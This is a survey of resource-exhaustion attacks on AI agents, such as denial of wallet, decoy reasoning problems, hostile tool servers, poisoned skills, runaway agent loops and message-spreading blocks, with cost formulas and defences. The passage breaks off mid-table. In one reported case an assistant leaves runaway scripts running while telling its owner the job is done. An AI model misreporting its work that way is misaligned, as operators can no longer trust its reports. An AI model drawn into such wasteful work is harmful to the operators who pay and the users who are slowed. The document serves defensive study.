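# Resource-exhaustion attacks between AI agents, and how to limit them

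## What these attacks are and what they use up

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a computer system do so much work that it serves its legitimate users worse or not at all. Between AI agents, such an attack can look like an ordinary request, correctly formed and permitted. Suppose a data firm runs agent B as a free public service, and agent A asks B to check twenty suppliers against public records and explain anything odd. The message is about fifty words long and costs A's owner a small fraction of a cent. B runs twenty searches, reads the results, works through the near matches and writes a report. If A discards the report unread and sends twenty more names, B has to repeat the process and the data firm pays for it again.

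An *agent* here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out without asking a person each time. Older trading systems choose actions by a fixed rule instead. Anyone who runs an agent like B needs to know how much work a stranger can make it do, and who else loses out while it does that work.

### What an agent's work consists of

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. Model providers bill by the token and usually charge more for writing than for reading. A model's *context* is everything it has to read at one call, including the standing instructions, the request, earlier messages, and the results of earlier steps. To get something from outside, the agent makes a *tool call*, a request to another program such as a search service or a database, and the reply goes back into the context. The *host* is the software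 around the model that assembles the context, passes calls to models and tools, and keeps or discards what comes back.

Keeping is expensive, because the model reads the whole context afresh at each call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, write the total down. If the opening context holds *P* tokens, each tool reply adds *T* tokens and the model runs *N* times, it reads

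*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

tokens altogether. Give agent B an opening context of 2,000 tokens and search replies of 1,000 tokens each. Twenty searches mean 21 model calls, and B reads 252,000 tokens, although the searches returned only 20,000. With forty searches the figure is 902,000, so doubling the searches has multiplied the reading by about 3.6. (The bill may climb more slowly than this, since many providers charge less for repeated text that they hold in a cache.) None of it requires an attacker. Re-reading is how an agent keeps track of a long task, and a host that simply threw old replies away would often break the task.

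Generating text also costs money, including text the user may never see. Many current models reason in intermediate text before they answer, which takes computing time and which providers generally bill as output. A 2025 attack named Overthink exploited this by planting decoy problems in text that a model would retrieve. The model reasoned about them at length, but its final answer stayed correct. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack through a tool server. The hostile server drew agents into long chains of wordy calls, with up to 658 times the output tokens of an undisturbed run, and then returned the right result. Someone who checks only the final answers would notice neither attack.

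The model can't easily detect any of this because it picks its next step from the task in front of it, while the host tracks total spending and the growth of the context. Unless the host shows the model those figures or enforces a ceiling itself, a twenty-first search looks as reasonable as the second. Since July 2026, each request in the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, has been independent of the one before. This does not remove the problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the host still assembles the conversation and the provider still bills for it.

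### What can run out

For an operator that runs the model on its own machines, the scarce resources are time and memory on the graphics processor (GPU). For every conversation in progress, the GPU stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read in a key-value cache. A bloated conversation fills more of the cache, so fewer conversations fit beside it and other people's tasks slow down. To measure this slowdown, Zhou and colleagues ran a fixed, harmless workload next to the tasks under attack and timed it.

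If an operator rents its model rather than running it on its own GPUs, a flood of requests can use up its quota, which is the provider's cap on the requests or tokens one account may use in a minute or a day. The provider then refuses further calls from that account, so one agent can lock out all the others that share it.

These attacks can also use up money and the time an agent has before a deadline. A fraud check that finishes after the payment has gone through is of little use, so an attacker may only need to slow the agent down.

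The last resource is the attention of the people who review what agents flag, which is probably the hardest of these resources to increase quickly. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, describes a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it. The case involves no attacker, but someone who could provoke such reports at will could keep a whole team busy. When reviewers or automatic checks fall behind, the operator has to choose whether the system lets unchecked items through (*fails open*) or holds them back (*fails closed*). Holding them back is safer against bad items but worse for everyone who is waiting.

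*Resource exhaustion* is the general term for the harm these attacks do. In a *denial of service*, the service becomes slow or unavailable. One form is *quota exhaustion*, in which every machine works but the account has used up its allowance. In a *denial of wallet*, the victim is left with a large bill or a spent budget, even if the service keeps responding throughout. Which of the two occurs can depend on whether the defender sets a spending limit. Zhang and colleagues note that if a session has a limit, the attack can use it up and interrupt the task, and if it has none, the cost keeps growing. An attacker can therefore still cause an outage when spending is capped, though the outage is small if the cap covers a single task and large if it covers the whole company.

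### Stolen keys

Theft of API keys, the secret codes with which a customer's programs identify themselves to a model provider, also ends in a shocking bill. Here, though, the thief wants the computation. Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to leading models at a fraction of the retail price, often on stolen keys. In cases that the team handled, thieves plugged exposed credentials into a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. (Unit 42 calls the keys "tokens" as well; here the word always means a unit of text.)

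A reseller of stolen access loses money on wasted tokens, whereas a denial-of-wallet attacker aims to waste them, so the output can be worthless. Revoking the stolen key ends the theft but does little against denial of wallet, because the victim's own host makes every call with the victim's own valid key. The attacker whom Zhang and colleagues study never holds a credential. Spending limits help against both kinds of attack. At least one attack, LeechHijack, falls between the two. A malicious tool slips extra jobs to an agent during legitimate calls, which gives the attacker useful computation without a key.

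### Hostile, compromised and careless agents

The sender of the excess work may be an agent whose operator built it to do harm. It may also be a trusted partner that somebody else has taken over. In the main scenario that Zhang and colleagues consider, an operator has approved a remote document service, and an attacker controls only the content of its replies, while its address, name and description stay the same. A list of approved partners keeps strangers out, but it doesn't limit how much text an approved partner sends or how often it invites another call. Finally, the sender may be an agent that malfunctions without anyone intending harm. It might retry a failed request without pausing, split a job into far too many pieces, or get into an exchange with another agent that neither of them ends.

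The three can look identical to B, at least for the first few minutes, which is the main reason to apply the same limits to all of them. A *budget* is a ceiling on the total tokens, money, calls or time that a task or agent may use. A *rate limit* is a ceiling on use per unit of time. *Isolation* is anything that stops one agent's use of capacity from reducing what others have. All of these act on consumption, which the host can measure as it happens, so the host can apply them without first deciding whether the sender is malicious or faulty.

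Intent matters later, when the operator chooses between blocking a partner permanently and calling its engineers. It also affects how tight the limits should be. An attacker, unlike a runaway loop, can learn roughly where a fixed ceiling is and stay below it by spreading the extra text over many turns. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to fixed ceilings, and also note that the same ceiling can cut off a long, honest job. Limits tuned only on past accidents will probably be too loose.

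### Why the attack pays

These attacks are worth mounting when a request costs the victim much more than it costs the attacker. If each request costs the attacker *a* and the victim *v*, an attacker who spends *S* imposes a cost of *S* × *v*/*a*. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens read, agent B's 252,000 tokens cost the data firm about 76 cents, not including any charge for writing. If A's message cost a twentieth of a cent, the ratio would be about 1,500 to one, and $10 spent on A's messages would cost the firm about $15,000. A could lower its own cost further by sending stock messages from a simple script instead of using a model.

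The general name for this flaw is asymmetric resource consumption, as listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Radical Notion's *CWE-405*, a copy of the catalogue entry, defines the weakness as one where an adversary can cause excessive consumption without having to "invest equivalent work or otherwise prove authorization". This definition suggests two defences, requiring the sender to do equivalent work or requiring it to show that it has a right to ask. A defender can also cap *v* directly with a budget.

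The ratio leaves out any work the attacker may do before the first request, such as the computing time Zhou and colleagues spent tuning their hostile server. A prepared server can then be used against many victims, so the preparation work per request falls as the attack goes on. The ratio also doesn't show who makes the request. In the compromised-service scenario, the victim's agent does, and the attacker only sends back a page of text.

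Published studies mostly report an *amplification factor* instead, which is the victim's resource use under attack divided by a stated baseline. Each factor needs its baseline beside it because studies use different ones. Zhang and colleagues divide the total input of a session by the input of its first model call. By that measure, agent B's honest job of twenty searches scores 126 (252,000 over 2,000) with no attack. Zhou and colleagues compare output tokens with those of an ordinary run of the same task, so an honest job scores about one. Neither factor includes what the attacker spent. A large factor therefore shows that an attack can harm the victim, but judging whether an attacker would bother also requires the cost ratio.

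### Earlier forms of the attack, and its place among current risks

The asymmetry is much older than language models. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, exploited the gap between a program's usual running time and its worst. A hash table, a common way of storing data, normally finds an entry in about one step however many entries it holds. Carefully chosen input can reduce it to a plain list, which the program must search item by item. They tried this on Bro, a system that inspects network traffic for intrusions. After six minutes of an attack that used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, a dedicated Bro server was using all of its processor and dropping as much as 71% of its traffic, leaving those packets uninspected.

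Universal hashing fixes this problem for hash tables. It picks the storage rule at random, so the sender cannot predict which entries will collide, and it runs about as fast as ordinary hashing. Agents have no equally clean fix, because the hash table's slow case was a defect, while long reading and repeated searching are a good part of what people deploy agents to do.

In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and co-authors applied the idea to machine learning with "sponge examples", inputs designed to increase the energy and time a neural network needs to answer. "Serverless" cloud platforms, which run a customer's small programs on demand, add capacity automatically and charge by use. They withstand a flood better than a fixed server would, as *Efficiency in the Serverless Cloud Paradigm* (2021) observes, but the harm shifts to the customer, who pays for the extra capacity. In *Denial of Wallet* (2021),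 Kelly, Glavin and Barrett defined the resulting attack as "forced financial exhaustion" and argued that it can get past defences meant for denial of service. That is plausible, since an alarm triggered only by an outage may never go off.

The usual reference on risks in language-model applications is a ranked list of ten from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists many security teams use. The last entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. It includes denial of wallet, resource-intensive queries, and copying a model by querying it at length, which is a different problem with some of the same remedies.

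OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that unbounded consumption has risen to sixth place. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says this is the largest rise of any entry and attributes the growing danger to reasoning models, models that process images and sound, and agents that turn one request into many. Invicti adds that OWASP has rebuilt the entry around cost asymmetry and now counts stolen credentials among the ways of exploiting it, so the official category is wider than denial of wallet as defined above.

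OWASP says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti, there were 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them with enough information to classify, and the ranking formula gives the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Sixth place therefore mostly reflects how worried practitioners are. It doesn't measure how often these attacks happen, and Zhang and colleagues expressly decline to estimate how common their own scenario is.

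## Estimating what one hostile input can cost a single agent

In the cost ratio *v*/*a*, *v* is the amount that one request can make the victim spend. An attacker can raise *v* by making a model write a longer answer, do more hidden reasoning, call tools more often, or carry large tool results from one call to the next. Longer chains of tool calls and retained results are the bigger danger for agents, because the usual safeguard, a limit on the length of each model response, does little to limit them.

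### Longer answers

A model generates text until it produces an end marker or reaches *M*, the maximum number of output tokens per call. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for short inputs that keep the end marker from appearing. They tested 13 open models, none larger than 30 billion parameters, with full access to each model's internals. One of them, Samantha, normally finished in about 314 tokens, prompt included, under a limit of 4,096. With a hostile input, it averaged about 3,950 tokens, and 95% of runs hit the limit. Overall, the hostile inputs produced text roughly 2 to 13 times the normal length.

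The attacker here is the user, so there is no legitimate task to disrupt, and anyone who looks at the output sees rambling. *M* bounds the damage per request exactly. The attack is also fragile. When one model, StableLM, chose its words more randomly, the share of runs that hit the limit dropped from 98% to 33%.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked models without access to their internals. They sent 20-token inputs through a commercial service to eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and counted a reply of more than about 4,000 tokens as a success. Finding a working input took 10,000 tokens on some models and up to 100,000 on others. The search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for an OpenAI model. Inputs tuned for one model mostly failed on unrelated ones, where replies usually stayed under 800 tokens. Replacing a model may therefore weaken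 an attack, though at these prices the attacker can easily afford to search again.

### Longer hidden reasoning

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires no access to the user's request, only to a web page, document or code repository that the agent will read. In one test, OpenAI's o1 answered factual questions with the help of Wikipedia pages. When the page contained a decoy problem, o1's hidden reasoning rose from about 570 tokens to 7,150. Its accuracy went from 91% to 95%, so a user would have noticed nothing except perhaps the wait. Accuracy suffered more on harder tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's falling from 80% to 66% on a set of murder mysteries.

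Reasoning counts as output, so *M* still caps it. But a reasoning model needs a high *M*. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the limit is too low, the model can use all its tokens on the decoy, and the user then pays for an incomplete or empty answer.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Under the same kind of attack, o3-mini used about 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 about 3,600, although both used about 560 on the clean questions. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the $50 per million output tokens that the researchers quote for Fable 5, a poisoned page can add as much as 20 cents to the cost of one question.

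They also tested coding agents, planting decoys in code, project documentation and *skills*, the bundles of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. With a poisoned skill, Codex running GPT-5.4 went from 186 reasoning tokens to 795, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 from 225 to 622, and OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 from 722 to 9,175. All three still passed every unit test, but the attack was not entirely hidden. Codex's output rose from 2,657 tokens to 9,929, and the researchers attribute the increase to intermediate files that the agents wrote while working on the decoys. A reviewer who looked beyond the finished program could find those files.

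### Longer chains of tool calls

An output limit of *M* tokens applies to a single model call. The limit resets after each tool reply, so *n* calls can produce up to *nM* tokens. Zhou and colleagues set *M* at 16,384 and the budget at six tool calls, which allows 98,304 tokens. The highest average they measured was 90,298. When they ran Overthink on the same models in a single turn, its highest average was 13,053.

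The hostile server was tested on six models, with 464 queries from two public collections of tool-use tasks. Mistral Large generated an average of 57,255 tokens under attack and 87 without it, an increase by a factor of 658. The smallest factor was about 66.

The attack also increased energy use, which rose from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159 for Llama 3.3 70B on one of the two collections. Peak use of the key-value cache, typically below 1% in normal operation, reached 35 to 74%. The harmless workload running alongside slowed by about half on average and by 65% in one case.

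Between 76% and 96% of the attacked queries, depending on the model and the collection, both ran long and ended in a correct answer. Without the attack, success rates ranged from 84% to 100%. The attack left most answers correct but did reduce correctness, with a gap of 19 percentage points for one model. A larger caveat is that the agents were simulated, with canned tool replies and one tool per task, so they couldn't look for another way to complete the task.

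Part of this carries over to newer models and to agents with many tools. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied business software whose customers pay a subscription while the provider pays for the agent's model calls. The attacker is a customer who also supplies one of the agent's tools. The agents kept checking the status of a background job after finishing the requested work, and every status report they received was true. In one case, calls rose from 5 to 200 in all three repetitions and stopped there only because the researchers had capped them. The largest increase in any test was to 94 times as many requests. The four main models attacked included Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and every attacked run passed the original task's checks. The researchers selected the tasks, so these figures show what is possible but are weak evidence about the average task.

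In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) poisoned 50 real skills by rewriting them so that coding agents would do needless work, such as repeated checks and long reports. Codex running GPT-5.5 used 6.0 times as many tokens on average, with a median of 4.4 and a maximum of 26.4. On one very simple task, the cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Another model judged that GPT-5.5 completed 88% of the tasks under attack, compared with 94% before. The average somewhat overstates the attack's effect because it uses the worst of about twenty hostile versions for each task. Most versions were run only once, so some of the excess must be luck.

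Zheng and Chen also found that the stronger model in each pair they tested was less affected. Attacks raised GPT-5.5's use to 6.0 times its normal level, against 10.1 times for GPT-5.4 Mini. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that newer models are more vulnerable, because Zheng and Chen compared large and small models by the ratio of attacked to normal use, whereas Kumar and colleagues compared successive generations by the number of reasoning tokens. A strong model can resist more of the useless work and still produce the larger bill, since its tokens cost more.

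### Results that stay in the context

The re-reading formula in the previous section comes from adding up the tokens read on each call. The first call reads the opening context of *P* tokens. Each later call reads *T* more tokens than the one before, because another tool result has joined the context, so call number *k* reads *P* + (*k* − 1)*T*. Over *N* calls, the total is *NP* + (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1))*T*, which equals *NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1)/2.

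If an agent starts with a context of 2,000 tokens and makes 20 calls, with results of 5,000 tokens each, the opening context accounts for 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 input tokens and the results for 190 × 5,000 = 950,000. The total is 990,000 tokens, or 495 times the first call. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) priced its experiments at list rates of July 2026, which work out at $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, the 990,000 tokens would cost $2.97 on Sonnet or $1.24 on Gemini. On GPT-5.5 Pro, at the $60 per million that Kumar and colleagues quote, they would cost $59.40.

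Caching lowers these bills. Of the 990,000 tokens the model reads, only 97,000 are new and the other 893,000 are repeats. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for repeats, the Sonnet bill would fall from $2.97 to about 56 cents. That discount is an assumption, but the share of repeats is realistic. In the most demanding *Clawdrain* runs, 91% to 95% of the input came from a cache. The discount shrinks the quadratic term but doesn't remove it, so a long enough session can still run up a large bill.

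Early tool results add the most input tokens because the model rereads them on every later call. In the 20-call example, the model reads the first result 19 times and the last one once. Zhang and colleagues checked this on GPT-5.5 by adding 400 tokens of padding to the replies of a document-search tool, without changing the user's task or the tool's description. When they padded only the first reply, each of the next three calls had about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every reply, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, although input counts from two of them were unusable.

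The model's context window limits how many tokens the agent can read. If the window holds *W* tokens, *N* calls can read at most *N* × *W*. Once the window is full, the host has to cut or summarise the history, or stop. Modern windows are so large that this limit gives little protection, since even the last call in the example reads only 97,000 tokens.

The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues show how much attackers who control an approved tool's replies can increase an agent's input and costs. They ran 243 sessions, some of them benign, on six model families. Most of the models were a generation or more old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the first call's input. The 69 attack sessions with dollar figures had a median cost of 72 cents and a maximum of $3.40, while the most expensive of nine benign sessions cost 2.5 cents.

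However, the benign sessions had a different task, so that contrast is less reliable than it looks. In a separate comparison, the researchers held every session to four turns. Constant padding raised the cost by only 25% on one provider and 31% on the other, and an attack that began with small replies and enlarged them later cost no more than the benign sessions. Most of the damage in the main experiments therefore probably came from longer sessions, so *N* matters most, but it is also the number the attacker controls least. On Llama 3.3 70B, the crude version of the attack ended within two turns in all nine runs, at an average factor of 23, while the version that began with small replies averaged 386.

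### A ceiling for one task

A defender who knows the settings of an agent can put these pieces together. The text that the model writes also tends to stay in the context, so in the worst case each call adds *T* + *M* tokens to what later calls must read. With an input price of *p* and an output price of *q*, the ceiling for one task is

*p* × [*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × (*T* + *M*)] + *q* × *N* × *M*.

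Keep the earlier example, add Zhou and colleagues' output limit of 16,384 tokens, and use Sonnet 4.6 prices of $3 and $15 per million. The input then costs $12.31 and the output $4.92, about $17 in all. (This assumes no caching, and a window large enough for the 408,000 tokens of the last call.)

The dollar figures from the experiments above are all well below the $17 ceiling, because models usually stop long before they exhaust every allowance. The ceiling is still useful for deciding which setting to tighten. Halving the output limit lowers it to about $10, while halving the number of calls lowers it to $5.40.

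The ceiling also shows how short replies add up over many calls. Suppose each check in a case like the 200-call one adds 100 tokens to a context that starts at 2,000 tokens. Five calls read 11,000 tokens in total, while 200 calls read 2.39 million, about 217 times as many tokens for 40 times as many calls.

### A test in a working assistant

The *Clawdrain* experiments are closer to real use than the simulations. Dong and colleagues installed a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source, self-hosted personal assistant, and connected it to commercial models with real billing. Much like Zhou and colleagues' hostile server, the skill made the agent complete a pointless multi-step procedure before the skill released the answer. The researchers report 6 to 7 times the normal token use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 9 times in a configuration that failed. In a wider set of runs on three models,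 input increased by between 2.7 and 16.4 times.

These figures are far below 658 because OpenClaw agents have a command line and wrote small scripts to produce the tedious output the procedure required. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in a run. It still had to coordinate the steps and re-read the growing history, so its input rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697 and its cost from 2 cents to 29. DeepSeek V4 Flash started using scripts sooner, and its cost stayed below three times normal.

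The most expensive run, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, consumed 310,394 input tokens, overflowed the model's context, and never returned the answer. It cost about $1.01, compared with 19 cents for a normal request. An operator who measures the damage only on completed tasks would leave this run out.

These measurements cover just one assistant with its default tools, and the normal request used as the baseline was only roughly comparable. Even so, for an agent that can write and run code, these single- and low-double-digit factors are probably a better guide than the simulator's factors in the hundreds.

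### Why the published factors disagree

The table sets out what each team counted and what it divided by.

| Study | Quantity counted | Baseline | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Hidden reasoning tokens | Same question, clean page | 46 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Same query, honest server | 658 |
| Zheng and Chen | Input and output tokens | Same task, original skill | 76 |
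| Yu and colleagues | Tool calls or requests | Same task, ending normally | 94 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens | First call of the same session | 14,293 |
| Dong and colleagues (*Clawdrain*) | Input tokens | An ordinary request | 16 |

Even within one row, the factor can depend more on the baseline than on the attack. Kumar and colleagues' factor of 46 comes from o1 on short reading-comprehension questions, where it normally used 160 reasoning tokens and used 7,440 under attack. On the murder mysteries, the factor was only 6 because o1 normally used more tokens, even though its total under attack was slightly higher, at 7,710. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' results, the model with the smallest factor, Seed-32B, wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, about 50% more than Mistral Large, whose factor was 658.

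Dividing the total by the tokens in the first call is even more misleading. If the opening context in the 20-call example shrinks from 2,000 tokens to 100, the total falls slightly, from 990,000 tokens to 952,000, but the factor jumps from 495 to 9,520. An attack with a five-figure factor can therefore result in a bill of a few dollars. Absolute amounts matter for planning, measured in tokens, dollars and seconds on the defender's own system and at the defender's prices.

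### How a few dollars become serious harm

A loss of $3.40 is minor, but it can become serious, most simply through high volume. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and consults a compromised document service in each. At Zhang and colleagues' median for attack sessions, this would cost about $7,150 a day, and at their maximum, $34,000. The same number of benign sessions would cost $140 a day at their median of 1.4 cents.

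Attacks on shared capacity do more damage per dollar. Li and colleagues ran a small model on a server with four older graphics cards and sent it ten hostile requests a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow. Each request kept the server busy for about four minutes. At that rate, about forty requests would be in progress at any moment, compared with fewer than two if each took ten seconds. As the server slows down, each request takes longer, so more pile up. After about 80 requests, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed or timed out. In the worst test, throughput fell to 1% of normal.

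A limit of 1,024 output tokens made almost no difference on that server. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable, which is too short for most purposes. A large provider has far more hardware and could handle ten requests a minute without difficulty, but many organisations run their own models on one or two machines.

Engorgio, by Dong and colleagues, reports the same effect on a rented service with up to four graphics processors. One hostile user in ten, or five in a hundred, was enough to slow everybody else down considerably. The paper explains that the other users' requests waited longer in the queue but took no longer to process.

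Even a very cheap attack can succeed when the agent has a deadline. In *Clawdrain*, one attacked run on DeepSeek took 24 seconds longer than normal and one on Gemini took 56 seconds longer, at a cost of well under a dollar each. Someone waiting for a news summary might not mind either delay, but both would be too long for a fraud check that has two seconds to return a verdict.

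## Estimating how far overload spreads between agents

The work caused by a hostile request ends with agent B if B's report goes to a person, but another agent would have to read the report and might start work of its own in response. The damage then depends on *r*, the average number of further runs each run sets off, where a run is one agent working through one task. When *r* is one half, a single request leads to about two runs in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and then the work stops. When *r* is exactly one, the work continues indefinitely at a steady pace. When *r* is above one, each round of runs is larger than the last until a resource runs out or a limit stops the growth.

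This sum covers only overload that travels in messages. Agents that share a quota can starve each other without exchanging any.

### Two agents that keep answering each other

Two agents that each answer every message they receive have an *r* of one. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange of this kind that lasted at least nine days. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw assistants that had email accounts, a chat server and command-line access. A researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux, two of the assistants, told them to keep responding to each other. The two agents used about 60,000 tokens, designed a protocol to coordinate their work, and set up a scheduled job that would check for new messages indefinitely.

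At $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents. If that figure counts only the messages, say 200 messages of 300 tokens each, and the agents re-read the whole conversation before every reply, they read about 6 million tokens, which cost about $18. Speed affects the bill more. Two agents that produce a message every ten seconds write 8,640 a day. They would fill a context of 200,000 tokens in under two hours, and would then spend about $5,000 a day on reading, before any discount for caching.

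The team's three other attempts to start a loop ended differently. In one, Ash checked its files for changes and stopped after about three minutes. In another, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but resolved the confusion in about six minutes. The third produced two background scripts with no end condition, which Ash left running while reporting that the job was done. A cap on conversation turns would not have stopped those scripts.

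The study began with a false alarm, when an owner saw two agents writing back and forth, panicked and shut Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Operators therefore need a log of who started each exchange, because without one an ordinary conversation can look like a runaway one.

Loops also start without an attacker. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a small office shop under a second agent that acted as its chief executive. Staff sometimes woke to find the two had chatted all night on their shared channel. One message gives the duration as 12 hours and 47 minutes, though the agents wrote that figure themselves. Anthropic gives no token count. It reports that firmer prompting eventually reduced these chats.

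Most frameworks for building agents offer a cap on turns, but developers sometimes leave it out or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 code repositories for loops that no effective limit covers. Their tool flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, the program adds each web search result to the history and calls the model again, and the loop ends only when the model stops requesting searches.

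Forty-seven projects are fewer than 1% of the total, but this is a lower bound because the tool finds only loops that are visible in the source code. It would miss a loop like the one between Ash and Flux, which came from an instruction in a chat.

### Delegation that fans out

Suppose that agent B now hands its work to four helpers, each helper hands work to four more, and the last level is three steps below B. One request then causes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 runs. If every run costs as much as B's original twenty searches, about 76 cents, the request costs the data firm about $64. In general, with *r* helpers per agent and *d* levels below the first, the number of runs is

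(*r*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*r* − 1).

Removing one level cuts the 85 runs to 21, while removing one helper per agent cuts them only to 40, so a defender who has to choose should limit depth first.

Delegation can reduce the total number of tokens read. If four helpers each do five of the twenty searches, they read 27,000 tokens apiece, or 108,000 together, compared with 252,000 when B does all twenty in one growing context. This reduction disappears when each helper expands its share of the job, so an attacker gains by making helpers repeat or widen the work.

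Long replies travel back up the tree. If all 64 agents at the bottom return 5,000 tokens and every level passes on the full text, B receives 320,000 tokens, which is too much for many models. If each helper instead sends B a 500-token summary, B receives 2,000. Summaries lose detail, but they are probably worth using in any tree more than one level deep.

Delay spreads upwards too. An agent usually waits for its slowest helper, so an attacker who wants to delay the answer needs to slow only one branch. If each of 64 agents at the bottom has a 2% chance of stalling, independently of the others, the chance that at least one stalls is about 73%.

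Messages can multiply faster in a shared channel than in a tree. In a publish-subscribe system, every subscriber to a channel receives each event posted there. If ten agents subscribe to one channel and each answers every message from the others, one post causes 9 replies, then 81, then 729. If the agents instead read all their new messages together and answered once per round, they would post at most ten messages per round. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of risks, describes this kind of cascade as a way to overwhelm message queues but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

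### Retries that multiply across layers

A program that gets an error often tries again. When several layers do this, the attempts multiply. Google's chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example in which three layers above a database each make up to four attempts, so one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database. An agent system can easily have three such layers, for instance a model that retries failed tool calls, a host that retries failed requests and an underlying software library that does the same.

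The full 64 calls occur only when every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of calls is (1 − *p*^64)/(1 − *p*). This is 2 calls when half the attempts fail, about 10 when 90% fail and about 47 when 99% fail. Retries add little load while a service is mostly healthy but a great deal once it is overloaded, so a test on a healthy system will not reveal the problem.

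A small excess of requests can start a growing overload. In Google's simplified example, a server can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the normal traffic, so it then rejects 200, then 300. If rejecting requests uses much of the server's capacity, the overload can persist even after normal traffic falls to 9,000 requests per second.

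A parent agent that receives a failed report may also hand out the whole subtask again. In the 85-run tree, suppose each delegating agent makes up to four attempts with each of its four helpers, and every attempt fails. Each level then multiplies the number of runs by 16, so the worst case is 1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,369 runs. A model may also reword the task on each attempt, so a host that looks for identical requests would miss the repetition. The simplest precaution is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the error up.

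### Agents that share a quota but never communicate

Suppose ten agents share one provider account with a quota of a million tokens per minute. Nine of them use 60,000 each, or 540,000 together. An attack pushes the tenth to 800,000. One task like the 990,000-token example every 75 seconds or so is enough to do this. Total demand is then 1.34 million tokens per minute, and the provider refuses about a quarter of it.

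A one-quarter refusal rate is a serious problem for the other nine agents because most agent tasks need many calls. If refusals fall at random, a task with twenty calls has about a 0.3% chance of completing without a refusal. Each refusal causes a delay, a retry or a failed task. The nine agents may run on different machines for different departments, so a diagram of which agents exchange messages would not show that they depend on each other.

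The same thing happens with any fixed pool of workers. Google describes a service with 1,000 worker threads that receives 1,000 requests per second. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second, so the service needs only 100 threads. If 5% of requests hang until a 100-second deadline, they alone would need 5,000 threads, so the service can handle only 19.6% of its traffic and returns errors for the rest. With a one-second deadline, the stuck requests would occupy only 50 threads and other requests would be unaffected. An agent host that keeps a worker waiting for each slow tool has the same weakness.

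Storage can run out in the same way. In another test, Shapira and colleagues sent about ten emails, each with a roughly 10-megabyte attachment, to an agent's account until the mail server stopped working. The agent did not warn its owner.

### One message that blocks a whole network

In *CORBA* (February 2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues studied whether one hostile message can spread through a group of agents and stop them all. They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who built the hostile tool server. The paper later appeared in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. An agent that accepts the message repeats a useless response and passes the message to its neighbours. The researchers count an agent as blocked if, from some point on, it gives that response every time the system calls on it.

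They built groups of three, five and ten agents with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks, and ran each set-up ten times. All the agents could see a shared conversation. In the groups of ten, the attack blocked between 30% and 92% of agents, depending on the model and the framework. It peaked after an average of 1.9 turns in all eight combinations of model and framework, so this figure probably reflects the shared conversation, in which every agent reads the message almost at once.

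The advantage of *CORBA*'s message over a cruder attack varied between groups. The cruder attack, which told agents to repeat an action and spread the request, blocked 31% to 64% of agents in the groups of ten. In one group of five that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, it blocked 74%, while *CORBA*'s message blocked only 22%.

Zhou, Li and colleagues also tried five network shapes. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among four models.

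| Network shape | Share of agents blocked | Turns to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 |
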